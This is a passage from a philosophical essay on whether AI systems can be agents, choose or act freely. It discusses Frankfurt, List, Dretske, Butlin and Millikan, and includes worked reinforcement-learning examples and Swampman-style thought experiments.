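Finally, a person can endorse or reject her own motives. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* gives his example of a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. Someone who wants a particular desire to move her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. According to notes from Pomona College, he held that an unwilling addict's will is not free because it isn't the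 will the addict wants to have. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

Frankfurt thought that humans are the only animals that evaluate their own desires in this way. If he was right, the gull is a wanton, and requiring endorsement for minimal agency would mean that gulls are not agents. The intuition about the gull must concern weighing or the ability to do otherwise.

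### Three conditions for free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a checklist for free will that applies to people, animals and machines alike:

- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

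These conditions fit distinctions that courts already make. A person who plans a crime normally meets all three, while a sleepwalker who causes harm does not.

List thinks that anything that meets the first condition also meets the second. When political scientists explain a vote by the voter's preferences, they assume that she had several parties to choose from, compared them and picked one. Without options, there would be nothing for her preferences to explain. If he is right, agency requires choice, and anyone who explains a machine's behaviour by its goals assumes that it chooses.

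Causal control has to be tested separately. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She would not have raised it without that intention, and she would still have raised it if she had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. Her intention therefore makes the difference, while the exact pattern of firing in her neurons does not, because a slightly different pattern would have had the same result.

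List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether our best explanation of its behaviour has to treat it as a choosing agent. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but List takes the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, while Dennett thinks agency consists in that success.

### Alternatives in a deterministic machine

A computer's detailed state normally determines what it does next, which seems to rule out the second condition. List replies that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it.

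The delivery robot might reach a fork in any of four detailed states, *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*, which differ in a few bits of memory. In all four it wants to deliver a parcel and believes that both roads are open and equally fast. Its program sends it left from *a* or *b*, and right from *c* or *d*. Someone who knows that it is in state *b* can predict that it will go left, but its beliefs and goals alone are compatible with either road. The robot is therefore deterministic when described in terms of bits and indeterministic when described in terms of beliefs and goals. List holds that only the second description matters for choice.

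One might object that this just describes ignorance. Under a coarse description, a shaken die can also land on any of six faces, and nobody thinks that it chooses. List can answer that the die has no goals and so fails the other conditions. That answer is less satisfying to someone who wants to know how the robot, being in state *b*, could have gone right.

Making the roads equally fast hides another difficulty in the example. If the left road is clearly faster, all four detailed states will lead left, and even the description in terms of beliefs and goals allows only one outcome. List wouldn't say that the choice has disappeared. He discusses Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other" when told to renounce his criticism of the Church. In List's view, Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. List himself avoids alcohol,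 so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses his drink.

These verdicts are reasonable, but they seem to require only that the agent considered another available option and would have taken it if its aims had been different, which is a weaker condition than an open future. The robot has alternatives in this sense whenever it compares two roads, even if it was always going to take the faster one. That is probably enough for minimal agency, since we don't think a gull chooses any less when one perch is obviously better than another.

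### A thermostat, a chess program and a player of Minecraft

At a stretch, one could say that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold, "wants" it to be warmer and "chooses" to switch on the heating. List does not attribute free will to it, because a mechanical explanation is available and simpler.

List also says that a chess computer that considers every legal move and plays the one its objective function ranks highest need not be described as choosing. It can be described as a system that passes from each position to a fixed next position. His conclusion is less secure here, because chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions and nobody could write out the rule that links each to the next. In practice, one would have to state the rule by referring to the objective function, and List admits in a footnote that this may not eliminate choice. He also says it is reasonable to attribute free will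 to a system that is too complex for other explanations to be feasible. A strong chess program seems to come close to that level of complexity, at least for the person playing against it.

Language-model agents are harder to dismiss. *Voyager* (2023) describes a program that explores Minecraft, an open-world video game in which players gather materials and make things. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains, Voyager uses the language model GPT-4 to propose its own tasks and write code that moves its character. Another part of the program, the critic, checks whether each task succeeded. Voyager uses the critic's feedback to retry failed tasks, and it stores the code from successful ones in a library so that it can use it in later, more difficult tasks.

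Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies List's conditions to Voyager and to a fictional military drone, and concludes that both have "functional free will". On this view, we should credit a system with free will if we need to do so to understand and predict it. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says the finding applies broadly to current agents built on language models. List is more cautious about particular systems. He also dislikes the label "functional free will", because it suggests there is a superior, physical kind of free will that such systems lack.

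Voyager fits the first two conditions fairly well. It pursues a task, responds to failure, and could have set itself a different task. Causal control is less clear, because language models sometimes give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded. To apply List's test, researchers could change the task that Voyager has recorded, leave everything else alone, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. They could then keep the task and change the wording around it. If the behaviour followed the task in both cases, the task would be making the difference.

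Voyager proposes its own tasks, which is more relevant to whether it can choose than how far it progresses in the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) records a much greater achievement than Voyager's, but an agent can be very good at reaching a goal that somebody else set.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that existing systems, including language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning, fail the first condition because they lack mental states. He reaches this conclusion both from the best interpretation of their behaviour and from their internal representations. List replies to similar doubts by citing Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models have internal representations of places and dates that stay stable when the prompt changes. This supports the claim that such models have something like beliefs, but it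 is weaker evidence that they want anything.

### Randomness is not choice

If machines can't choose because their programs fix what they do, adding chance might seem to help. Language models already use chance. A model scores each candidate for the next word and usually picks one at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be picked. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores affect the pick.

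Suppose a landing program works in the same way. It gives "land" a score of 2 and "go round again" a score of 1. At temperature *T*, the probability that it lands is

P(land) = e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T)).

At a temperature of 1, the probability that the program lands is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. At 0.5 it is about 88%. The probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0, so at very low temperatures the program almost always lands.

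In a hundred identical approaches at temperature 1, the program would land about 73 times and go round about 27 times. Its information and scores would be the same every time, so they couldn't explain why it went round on one approach and landed on another. Raising the temperature makes the program's behaviour more varied but doesn't give it more control over what it does.

Randomness can even reduce the program's control. Suppose the program detects a truck on the runway and lowers the score for landing to −3. At temperature 1, it would still land about once in every 56 approaches, but with the temperature near 0 it would never land. The predictable version responds better to what it has detected, so the case that it chooses is stronger, if either version does.

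The "random" numbers a computer draws usually come from a deterministic procedure, so restarting it from the same point produces the same numbers. An agent can still make good use of chance, as a hare does if it zigzags unpredictably to escape a dog. But the zigzagging looks like an action because it serves the hare's goal of getting away.

### Powers that can go either way

Some philosophers think List's alternatives are too weak for agency of any kind. Anthony Kenny contrasted natural powers, such as the power of fire to burn wood, with "two-way" powers, which their owner can use or not use. Fire can't touch dry wood without burning it. Helen Steward holds that every action is the use of a two-way power, and that many nonhuman animals have such powers.

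The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the reasoning behind such views. Stumbling, blushing and waking at a noise happen to us, and it seems relevant that we can't avoid them. Some philosophers add that an agent must itself cause its actions, and that if something else makes an event inevitable, that thing is the cause rather than the agent.

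By this standard, the delivery robot doesn't act when its detailed state makes it go left. Adding a random-number generator wouldn't help, because the generator would then determine which way the robot goes. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier similarly suggests reserving "agent" for something that things can be "up to", and asks whether language models qualify. But this phrase doesn't establish which side is right, since List says that his order in a restaurant is up to him even though it is entirely predictable.

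The demand for two-way powers also has the awkward consequence that if determinism is true, nobody has ever acted, including the gull. A physicist could then discover that there are no agents without learning anything new about what people and gulls do. Addiction is another difficult case, because an addict who takes a drug from an irresistible urge still seems to be doing something. Defenders have replies to such examples, but they would need a very good argument to show that minimal agency depends on whether physics is deterministic.

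### Acting without an alternative

Frankfurt (1969) argues in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that a person can be responsible for an action even if he couldn't have done anything else. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and can tell in advance what Jones will decide, perhaps because Jones's face twitches before one decision but not the other. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

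Frankfurt argues that Black's plan played no part in what happened. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt therefore proposes a narrower principle, that a person is excused if he acted as he did *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

The example also bears on agency, because if a responsible action can lack alternatives, then an action can lack them. Suppose engineers install a monitor in the delivery robot that would force it left if it were about to go right. The robot compares the roads and goes left, so the monitor never intervenes. The comparison explains the turn just as it would if there were no monitor, and it would be strange if an idle device could stop the robot from being an agent.

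Uzquiano's *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply known as the flicker of freedom. Black needs some early sign of what Jones is going to decide, and Jones could have given a different sign, so he had a small alternative after all. A sign such as a twitch seems too slight to matter, because Jones doesn't twitch on purpose. But defenders of two-way powers can make a better reply. If Black had taken over Jones's brain, the resulting movement would not have been Jones's action. So Jones did have the alternative of not performing the action himself.

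Even some philosophers who think that freedom is compatible with determinism are unconvinced by Frankfurt. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that his stories shouldn't persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires alternatives. The example probably can't settle that dispute, but it makes it plausible that whether someone acts depends mainly on what actually produced the behaviour, and this can be the same in a deterministic machine as in one that relies partly on chance.

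### Autonomy under another name?

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List confuses free will with functional autonomy, the ability to choose and adapt without a human stepping in. It proposes three levels. The first is functional autonomy, which a driverless car has because it pursues a fixed end flexibly. The second, strong free will, also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which the paper says depends on conscious experience and on emotions such as guilt and pride. The third, moral responsibility, requires sensitivity to norms as well. The paper places all current AI systems at the first level.

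Part of this disagreement is about words. List says that free will in his sense isn't enough for moral responsibility, and he would accept that a driverless car can't feel guilty. The paper also cites studies in which people attributed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious. These studies are evidence of how people use the term, but people could be wrong about what choosing requires.

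The paper's point about the origin of goals is more substantial. Following the philosopher Robert Kane, it argues that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, and that a goal coded by a developer isn't the system's own. But developers don't code a language model's goals line by line. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* compares making such a model to training an animal, and notes that the developers' explicit intentions don't fully determine how the model behaves. This weakens the idea that the machine only carries out its maker's wishes. Still, a goal that nobody intended isn't automatically the machine's own in Kane's sense, just as people don't choose their phobias.

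Kane's requirement is too strong for minimal agency, since a gull is a minimal agent but not the ultimate source of its appetite for fish. The requirement is more plausible as a condition of responsibility.

### Choosing without experience

In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) objects to an earlier version of List's account, arguing that an agent without conscious experience might be unable to choose at all. The sentence "I want to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond" can describe a plan to copy a desk that once stood there or a plan to go there and build the replica. The speaker knows which plan is meant, though a listener may not. MacBride thinks that the speaker knows because there is something it is like to have the thought, and that without experience the content of thoughts would remain indeterminate.

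MacBride applies this to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The student, whom MacBride calls Pierre, knows what "I love my mother" means because he knows what loving her is like. MacBride argues that without this knowledge, Pierre couldn't tell which option fitted his desires and would be unable to choose.

The argument is fairly persuasive about Pierre, whose decision depends on love and grief, but much less so about the robot at the fork. If the left road's closure reliably causes a state that makes the robot turn right, that state has enough content to guide the turn. There may be no fact about whether the state means "road closed" or "route unusable", but the robot can still choose. MacBride rejects the view that such causal links fix content. Even if he is right that they leave some ambiguity, ambiguity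 prevents a choice only when the possible meanings favour different options.

### Responsibility and moral status

Much of the interest in machine choice comes from what people think it would imply. Martela, quoted by Aalto University, says that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI system. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* warns that developers could exploit this by claiming that "the system decided, not us". But crediting a machine with a choice doesn't have to excuse anyone. A company that releases a driverless car can be liable for the car's choices, as an employer can be for an employee's.

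Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, gives a reason to think that many artificial agents can't be responsible. In reinforcement learning, a reward function specifies what counts as success. Suppose it gives an agent 10 points for cheese and none for grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always go for the cheese. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. If the cheese is replaced with something bad and the grapes with something good, the agent can't knowingly and competently do the good thing or learn to want to, so it seems unfair to blame it.

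Sripada considers several ways out:

- A larger world with more options leaves the reward function in charge.
- Random departures from the best action only make the agent less predictable.
- A second reward function that selects the first would itself need specifying in advance.
- One could reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires, and let it reason about what that is. But its maker could equally have rewarded it for serving its own interests, and it would then have no motive to act on the moral principles it discovered.

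The argument doesn't assume determinism. Sripada adds that if people are also reinforcement-learning agents, which he regards as an open empirical question, they can't truly be responsible either.

One weak point in Sripada's argument is the step from the reward function to what the agent wants. A reward function shapes a system during training, but the finished system may run without one, and it may have come to pursue something that was only correlated with reward. Such a system could knowingly pass up what its training rewarded. But its aims would still come from a process it didn't control, so this objection changes the details of the argument more than it weakens it.

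Sripada's conclusion is about responsibility, and he allows that a complex agent of this kind can deliberate, plan and choose. The cheese-seeker can weigh two routes to the cheese, and it acts when it takes one. Semler draws a further distinction between agents whose actions can be morally wrong and agents we can also hold responsible. Semler argues that existing AI systems are neither, so delegating moral decisions to them is wrong even if their outputs are accurate, because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour.

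Moral status is a separate matter. A being has moral status if we should take account of it for its own sake. Most people think we should do this for a baby, even though a baby isn't responsible for anything. Semler takes no position on how moral status relates to moral agency. Some philosophers think agency could be enough for moral status, even without feeling. On this view, it is bad for someone if what she wants doesn't happen, whether or not she feels disappointed. If a novelist wants her last manuscript to survive and someone secretly burns it, she seems to have suffered a loss even if she never finds out. An agent with desires but no feelings could apparently suffer the same kind of loss.

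The obvious reply is that the loss matters because the novelist is a conscious person who cares about her book. The argument also implies, if having any goal is enough, that closing a road wrongs every delivery robot that had planned to use it. Its defenders can avoid this by requiring more than minimal agency, such as the ability to evaluate one's goals and endorse or reject them, which Frankfurt thought only people do. That would exclude the robot, but also the gull, so they would still need to appeal to feeling, or something else, to explain why hurting a gull is wrong.

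## Does it matter whether the system learned what it does?

A delivery robot may find its way through a town using a map an engineer loaded into it, while a pigeon has to learn its way around by flying. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that this kind of difference is crucial to agency, because nothing can act unless it has learned. His view does not exclude machines as such, since many now learn too.

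### Behaviour caused by what a state indicates

Dretske defined action as behaviour that thought governs. The causal theory of action requires only that beliefs and desires cause the behaviour in the right way. Dretske added that a thought must cause the behaviour because of what the thought is about, which is its content. Suppose someone shouts "Avalanche!" on a mountain. The shout brings down some snow because it is loud, and it makes a skier turn back because of what the word means.

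Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions for a type of behaviour, B, to be an action:

1. Some type of internal state, R, correlates with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. At first it pecks at all sorts of things. Its visual system goes into a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, but this state has no special connection with pecking. The pellets taste good, so the bird gradually starts to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the state now represents a red pellet, or amounts to the bird's "believing" that one is there. It causes the pecking because of its content, since the connection would not have formed if the state had correlated with gravel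 instead.

Dretske distinguished what triggers a behaviour from what set up the system to behave that way. *The Nature of Consciousness* illustrates this with a thermostat. A fall in temperature triggers the device's response, but the structural cause is that people designed it to turn on the furnace when the temperature falls. A bird that pecks for pellets differs because its own experience with pellets set up the pecking. Dretske also discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season, but evolution connected that state to the change of colour. On Dretske's account, neither the plant nor the thermostat acts, because neither learned its response.

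### Can intelligence be artificial?

In *Can intelligence be artificial?*, Dretske (1993) concluded that it cannot. As Butlin reports the argument, genuine intelligence must be a product of learning, and nothing artificial can be a product of learning.

The second premise is hard to accept now that engineers build machines that learn. Butlin notes that Dretske himself had mentioned learning in connectionist systems, networks of simple units whose connections change with training. The engineer who builds such a network gives it a way of learning, much as evolution gave the bird one, but doesn't supply everything the network ends up able to do. In earlier correspondence with Dennett, Dretske had allowed that an artefact could acquire states with a meaning of their own, as long as it wasn't created with them. That position is more defensible, because it rules out agency in an autopilot with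 fixed rules but leaves it open for a trained network.

### A classifier and a game-player

Butlin argues that once learning machines are included, Dretske's conditions admit too many of them. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, assigns an image a probability for each of 1,000 categories, and supervised learning adjusts its connections to make the correct label more likely. After training on many images, one pattern of activity inside the network may correlate with pandas and lead to the output "panda". The pattern leads to that output because it correlates with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions. But AlexNet doesn't pursue any goal, because classifying images is only its function, just as pumping blood is the function of a heart.

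Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that reached human-level performance at Atari video games in 2015. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and chooses among the moves a human player could make. It learns by reinforcement, with the change in score as its reward. It trains on one game at a time and loses the ability to play that game when it trains on another.

Unlike AlexNet's image labels, DQN's moves affect its next input. To play well, DQN has to learn moves that have instrumental value, meaning they earn nothing immediately but make later points possible.

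Butlin therefore proposes that an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively, in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs change later inputs and tend to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. DQN meets this condition, but AlexNet does not.

The requirement also excludes some systems that learn from rewards. A program might learn which of several slot machines pays best, but pulling a lever doesn't change the choice it faces next, so Butlin doesn't count such programs as agents in general. Dretske's bird is similar if it learns only to peck at the red pellets in front of it, since the food comes immediately. A better example would be a bird that learns to push through a hedge because there are pellets on the other side.

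### How a reward reaches an earlier move

In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas distinguishes reward from expected value. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans is not, but it has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee.

DQN learns expected values by a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it compares this estimate with what it has just found out. The difference is called the temporal-difference error:

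R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The system then changes Q(s, a) by the error multiplied by a fraction called the step size.

Suppose a game offers two opening moves. Taking a coin pays 3 and ends the round. Opening a door pays nothing but leads to a room where taking the treasure pays 10 and ends the round. Let the step size be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, with all estimates starting at 0. The system opens the door and takes the treasure three times:

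| Round | Error for the door | New value of the door | Error for the treasure | New value of the treasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

After three rounds, the value of opening the door is 4.5, which is higher than the coin's immediate reward of 3, even though opening the door has never itself produced a reward. With more practice, this value would approach 9 (0.9 × 10).

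The system has to explore to discover this. If it had tried each opening move once, the coin would have a value of 1.5 and the door 0. If it then always took the move with the higher value, it would take the coin forever. If the discount factor γ were 0, the door's value would stay at 0 however often the treasure followed.

Haas compares this kind of learning to improving a weather forecast. On Monday someone puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, but by Tuesday it looks more like 60%. They can lower Monday's estimate without waiting for Saturday. In the game, the system similarly uses the new value of the treasure to correct its estimate for the door before the round is over. AlexNet's training has no such step, because it compares each output only with the correct label for that image.

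Some animals seem to learn in a similar way. Haas reports that research in the 1990s found that the temporal-difference algorithm closely describes how dopamine neurons in the mammalian brain fire when things turn out better or worse than expected. This suggests that a machine and a mammal may share part of a procedure as well as a result, which is a stronger equivalence than the one between a bird and an aeroplane. But the match covers only one part of how they learn. A programmer also decides what counts as a reward for DQN, while an animal's brain has to derive rewards from sensations such as the taste of an apple, and researchers still disagree about how it does so.

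Butlin's distinction can apply to different stages in the training of a single system. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a text. Butlin considers this very similar to supervised learning, because the text supplies the correct answer and the model's guess doesn't change the words that follow. He concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent, even though it later writes long passages in which each word becomes part of its next input. Many models then undergo reinforcement learning, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to them.

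### Looking ahead

DQN can give a high value to opening a door because doing so has led to good results, without working out where the door leads. Other systems learn a model of their environment, which records what state each action leads to and what reward to expect there. They use it to compare sequences of actions before choosing one.

*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, whether or not they search ahead with a model. It adds that those that do are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons.

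The difference shows up when circumstances change. Suppose the treasure pays only 2 after the three rounds above, and the system has also tried the coin three times, so the coin's value is about 2.6. A Q-learning system that always takes the move with the higher value will keep opening the door. The door's value even rises to about 6.2 in the next round, because the system updates it before finding the smaller treasure. It takes six rounds to fall below the coin's value. A system that searches ahead takes the coin after finding the smaller treasure once, because it calculates that the door is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is less than the coin's 3.

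Millikan (2008), in *Some Different Ways to Think*, describes Dennett's similar distinction among animals. Natural selection alone shapes the behaviour of "Darwinian creatures". "Skinnerian creatures" also learn from reward and punishment, "Popperian creatures" can try things out in their heads, and "Gregorian creatures" learn from culture as well. In these terms, DQN is Skinnerian and the system that searches ahead is Popperian.

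The searching system seems to have a reason for taking the coin. Its record of the smaller treasure explains the choice and could also affect other plans involving the treasure. But the system needn't be able to assess whether this is a good reason. According to Dung, an agent acts for reasons only if it can reflect on them, so searching ahead is not enough by that standard.

### Could evolution or an engineer do the same work?

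Dennett objected that Dretske gave no good reason why learning has to establish the link between a state and behaviour, when evolution or design could do it too. A cuckoo chick's first act on hatching is to try to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which it has had no chance to learn. But natural selection also works by trial and error, and chicks that removed their rivals presumably got more food and left more descendants. So the chick's response to eggs, much like the bird's response to red pellets, exists because of what it achieved, though the trials happened to the chick's ancestors.

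Dretske held that reasons explain only behaviour that an animal acquires during its own life, and he accepted the consequence that there are no innate beliefs. Haas's description of a "Pavlovian" system gives some support for treating unlearned behaviour separately. The system produces automatic responses such as licking water, which are probably products of evolution and don't appear to be under the animal's control.

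But perhaps we hesitate to call the cuckoo's behaviour action because it is so rigid, not because it is innate. Imagine a chick that hatches with a grasp of how eggs roll. If a twig blocks one route to the edge of the nest, the chick tries another that it can see will work. It has learned nothing, yet there seems little reason to deny that it acts.

Butlin considers the argument that agency must require learning because otherwise thermostats and scarlet gilias would be agents. He rightly calls this argument simple but unsatisfying, since other conditions, such as being able to compare the results of different actions, also exclude them. He also suggests that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. He says a full defence of the learning requirement would need more than this, and grants Dretske the requirement for the sake of argument.

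The idea of independence is appealing, but it has an awkward result for machines that plan. Butlin denies that a program is an agent if it merely finds the best course of action using a model its programmer supplied. Suppose one delivery robot built its map by driving around a town for a month, and an engineer gave another an identical map. On Butlin's view, when the two robots plan the same detour from the same information, only the first acts.

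If the second robot can't correct its map, it will do worse when the roads change. This limitation concerns the robot's ability to learn in future. An engineer could give the first robot the same limitation by switching off its learning, without changing its past. Butlin rejects defining agents by their capacity to learn. He starts instead from actions, which he defines by how they come about, so a trained system remains an agent after its engineers have "frozen" it.

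### Swampman

Davidson's Swampman is the most famous thought experiment about whether a mind needs a history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and cannot recognise Davidson's friends, since he has never met them.

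Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, agrees that Swampman doesn't think. One of her arguments is that thinking is an activity with a purpose. An organ that focused light for no purpose wouldn't be an eye. Similarly, a brain that no history of selection has shaped has no purpose, so thinking is no more the function of Swampman's brain than making good soup for a cannibal would be.

Another argument, from Millikan, is that Swampman's present dispositions can't settle whom his thoughts are about. Suppose he sees a woman in the garden and takes her for Davidson's wife, when she is really the wife's sister. This is a mistake only if his thought was about the wife and not about anyone who looks like her. His dispositions include how he would respond to a lookalike, a disguise or a laboratory illusion, and Millikan sees no principled way to decide which of these responses count. Davidson's own thoughts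 are about his wife because of his history with her.

This is persuasive about thoughts of particular people, but actions often don't require such specific thoughts. If a branch falls towards Swampman and he steps out of the way, it makes no difference whether his inner state refers to branches or to any large falling object. Either way, the state registers the danger and directs the step. Millikan would say that nothing in him can function properly or improperly. A functionalist can reply that Swampman has a state that plays the role of wanting to avoid injury, and that stepping into the branch's path would frustrate it.

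Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. This has odd results once Swampman starts learning. Suppose he walks into the kitchen and learns by trial and error to work a new coffee machine. Pressing the right button would be an action because he learned to do it, but walking to the machine would not, because he never learned to walk. Yet he seems to have walked there because he wanted coffee, and he would have taken another route if the door had been locked.

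*Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who favour a scientific account of the mind. Their main reason for not accepting theories like Millikan's was that they found it implausible to deny that Swampman has contentful mental states. Such reactions don't refute a theory, particularly when the case is so far-fetched.

Millikan also considers whether the dispute is only about words. She recalls William James's story of campers who walked around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept its belly towards them. In one sense they went around the squirrel, and in another they didn't. Usually both senses apply, so people don't have to choose between them. Millikan argues that the Swampman dispute is more substantial than the one about the squirrel. Still, in animals, abilities and the history of learning that produces them nearly always occur together, so the ordinary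 use of "acting" gives little guidance about cases where only one is present.

### A network copied to a second machine

Machines often perform tasks they have never practised, because software can be copied. Engineers can train a network to play a game, then copy the strengths of its connections to a second machine, which immediately plays as well as the original.

The copy has its connections because they worked well in the first machine, so its resemblance to the original isn't an accident, as Swampman's is. Millikan gives copying a central role in explaining why members of a species are alike, so someone with a historical view of agency might say the copy inherits its purposes from the original. Butlin's wording is stricter. He says an output is an action only if the system itself has undergone the learning, and that his claims concern particular running systems, not algorithms. Taken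 literally, this means the second machine isn't an agent.

Counting the copying as a continuation of the original learning makes it harder to exclude another case. Suppose engineers record which move a reinforcement-learning system makes in each situation, then use supervised learning to train a new network to make the same moves. Butlin denies that the new network is an agent. Its moves have instrumental value, but its own training only compared them with the recorded moves and ignored what they led to. Copying a file also reproduces the numbers without regard to what they achieve in a game.

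The copy does have the original's whole internal organisation, while the mimic may produce the same moves in another way. If this is why the copy is an agent and the mimic isn't, then agency depends on present organisation, and much of the reason for holding the historical view is gone. But if only history matters, it is hard to see why the two should be treated differently, since both owe their moves to another system's learning.

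*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, distinguishes acquiring a new state that represents something from having an existing state that comes to represent something. Engineers could load a machine with states that don't yet represent anything but are "destined" to do so. On this view, the copied network's states could become representations once it is in use. But the network's connections might stay the same throughout its first game, so if it became an agent during that game, it would do so without any change in how it chooses its moves.

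Suppose a third machine gets the same connections by pure chance. Even for a small network with 1,000 connections and 256 possible strengths for each, the number of combinations is

256¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴⁰⁸.

In practice, nobody will ever find the right weights for a difficult game by accident, so competent play is excellent evidence that a network got its ability from training, design or copying. Knowing which history it had also helps predict how it will perform. A network trained with delayed rewards in varied conditions is more likely to do well in a new situation than one fitted to a few recorded games.

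None of this shows that history is part of what agency is, though it could be. Whether a banknote is genuine, for example, depends on where it came from, even if a perfect forgery is physically identical. People care about that origin because a currency would fail if anyone could print it. It is less clear why the origin of an ability should matter to minimal agency. If the trained, copied and accidental machines all compare the results of their options and choose accordingly, their behaviour depends on those results in the same way.

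Butlin's best argument for history is that accounts based on present reasoning have trouble telling AlexNet from DQN. Once trained, both turn an image into a set of numbers and select the highest, without much reasoning. One could say that DQN's numbers are estimates of future reward because they match the rewards that tend to follow its moves. That match is a fact about the present, but it makes a frozen DQN only a borderline agent, since the system needn't represent what its moves lead to. Its history of learning from consequences may be the strongest reason to count it as an agent. A system that searches ahead doesn't need such a history to count as one, because it works out the consequences each time it chooses.

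## What makes a successful performance skilled?

A system can act without being skilled. A delivery robot that compares two detours is acting even if it usually picks the slower one. Success doesn't guarantee skill either, since a calculator that always displays 92,996 gives the right answer to 347 × 268. A skilled performance has to succeed in the right way, and philosophers disagree about what that way is.

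### Writing grammatically by chance

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses skill to solve a puzzle about virtue. He holds that people become just by doing just actions, but anyone who does just actions seems to be just already, as anyone who writes grammatically seems to know grammar. Aristotle replies that this isn't true even of grammar. A person can write a grammatical sentence by chance or because someone else told them what to write. To write as someone who knows grammar, they must draw on their own knowledge of it.

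A student who accepts every suggestion from a grammar checker hands in a grammatical essay, but makes mistakes again without the checker. Similarly, the motors that repeated a pilot's recorded landing depended on the pilot's ability. A program that composes new French sentences, by contrast, contains whatever produces them, whether or not that is knowledge.

Aristotle then contrasts skill, or craft, with virtue. A table is good if it is well made, whatever the carpenter's motives. But to act justly, a person must know what they are doing, choose the action for its own sake, and act from a firm character. Of these conditions, only knowledge matters in a craft. In virtue, knowledge counts for little, and choice and character count for almost everything. People develop these by repeatedly acting well. Aristotle compares those who only theorise about virtue to patients who listen carefully to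 their doctors but don't follow the advice.

Echeñique notes that health or a clean victory can come about by chance as well as through medicine or athletic skill. So making a table as good as a carpenter's doesn't make a machine a carpenter. By Aristotle's standard, the machine would also need knowledge of its own, but it wouldn't need to choose carpentry for its own sake, which many good carpenters don't do.

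Choice also matters to skill because people can show a skill by choosing not to use it in the normal way, a point that *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017) takes from Aristotle. For example, only a very good player can lose a match on purpose without anyone noticing. Virtue is different, because refusing to give money to a poor person does not show generosity. A chess program on its "easy" setting also loses games it could have won, but its user chose to make it play worse.

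### Habit and skill

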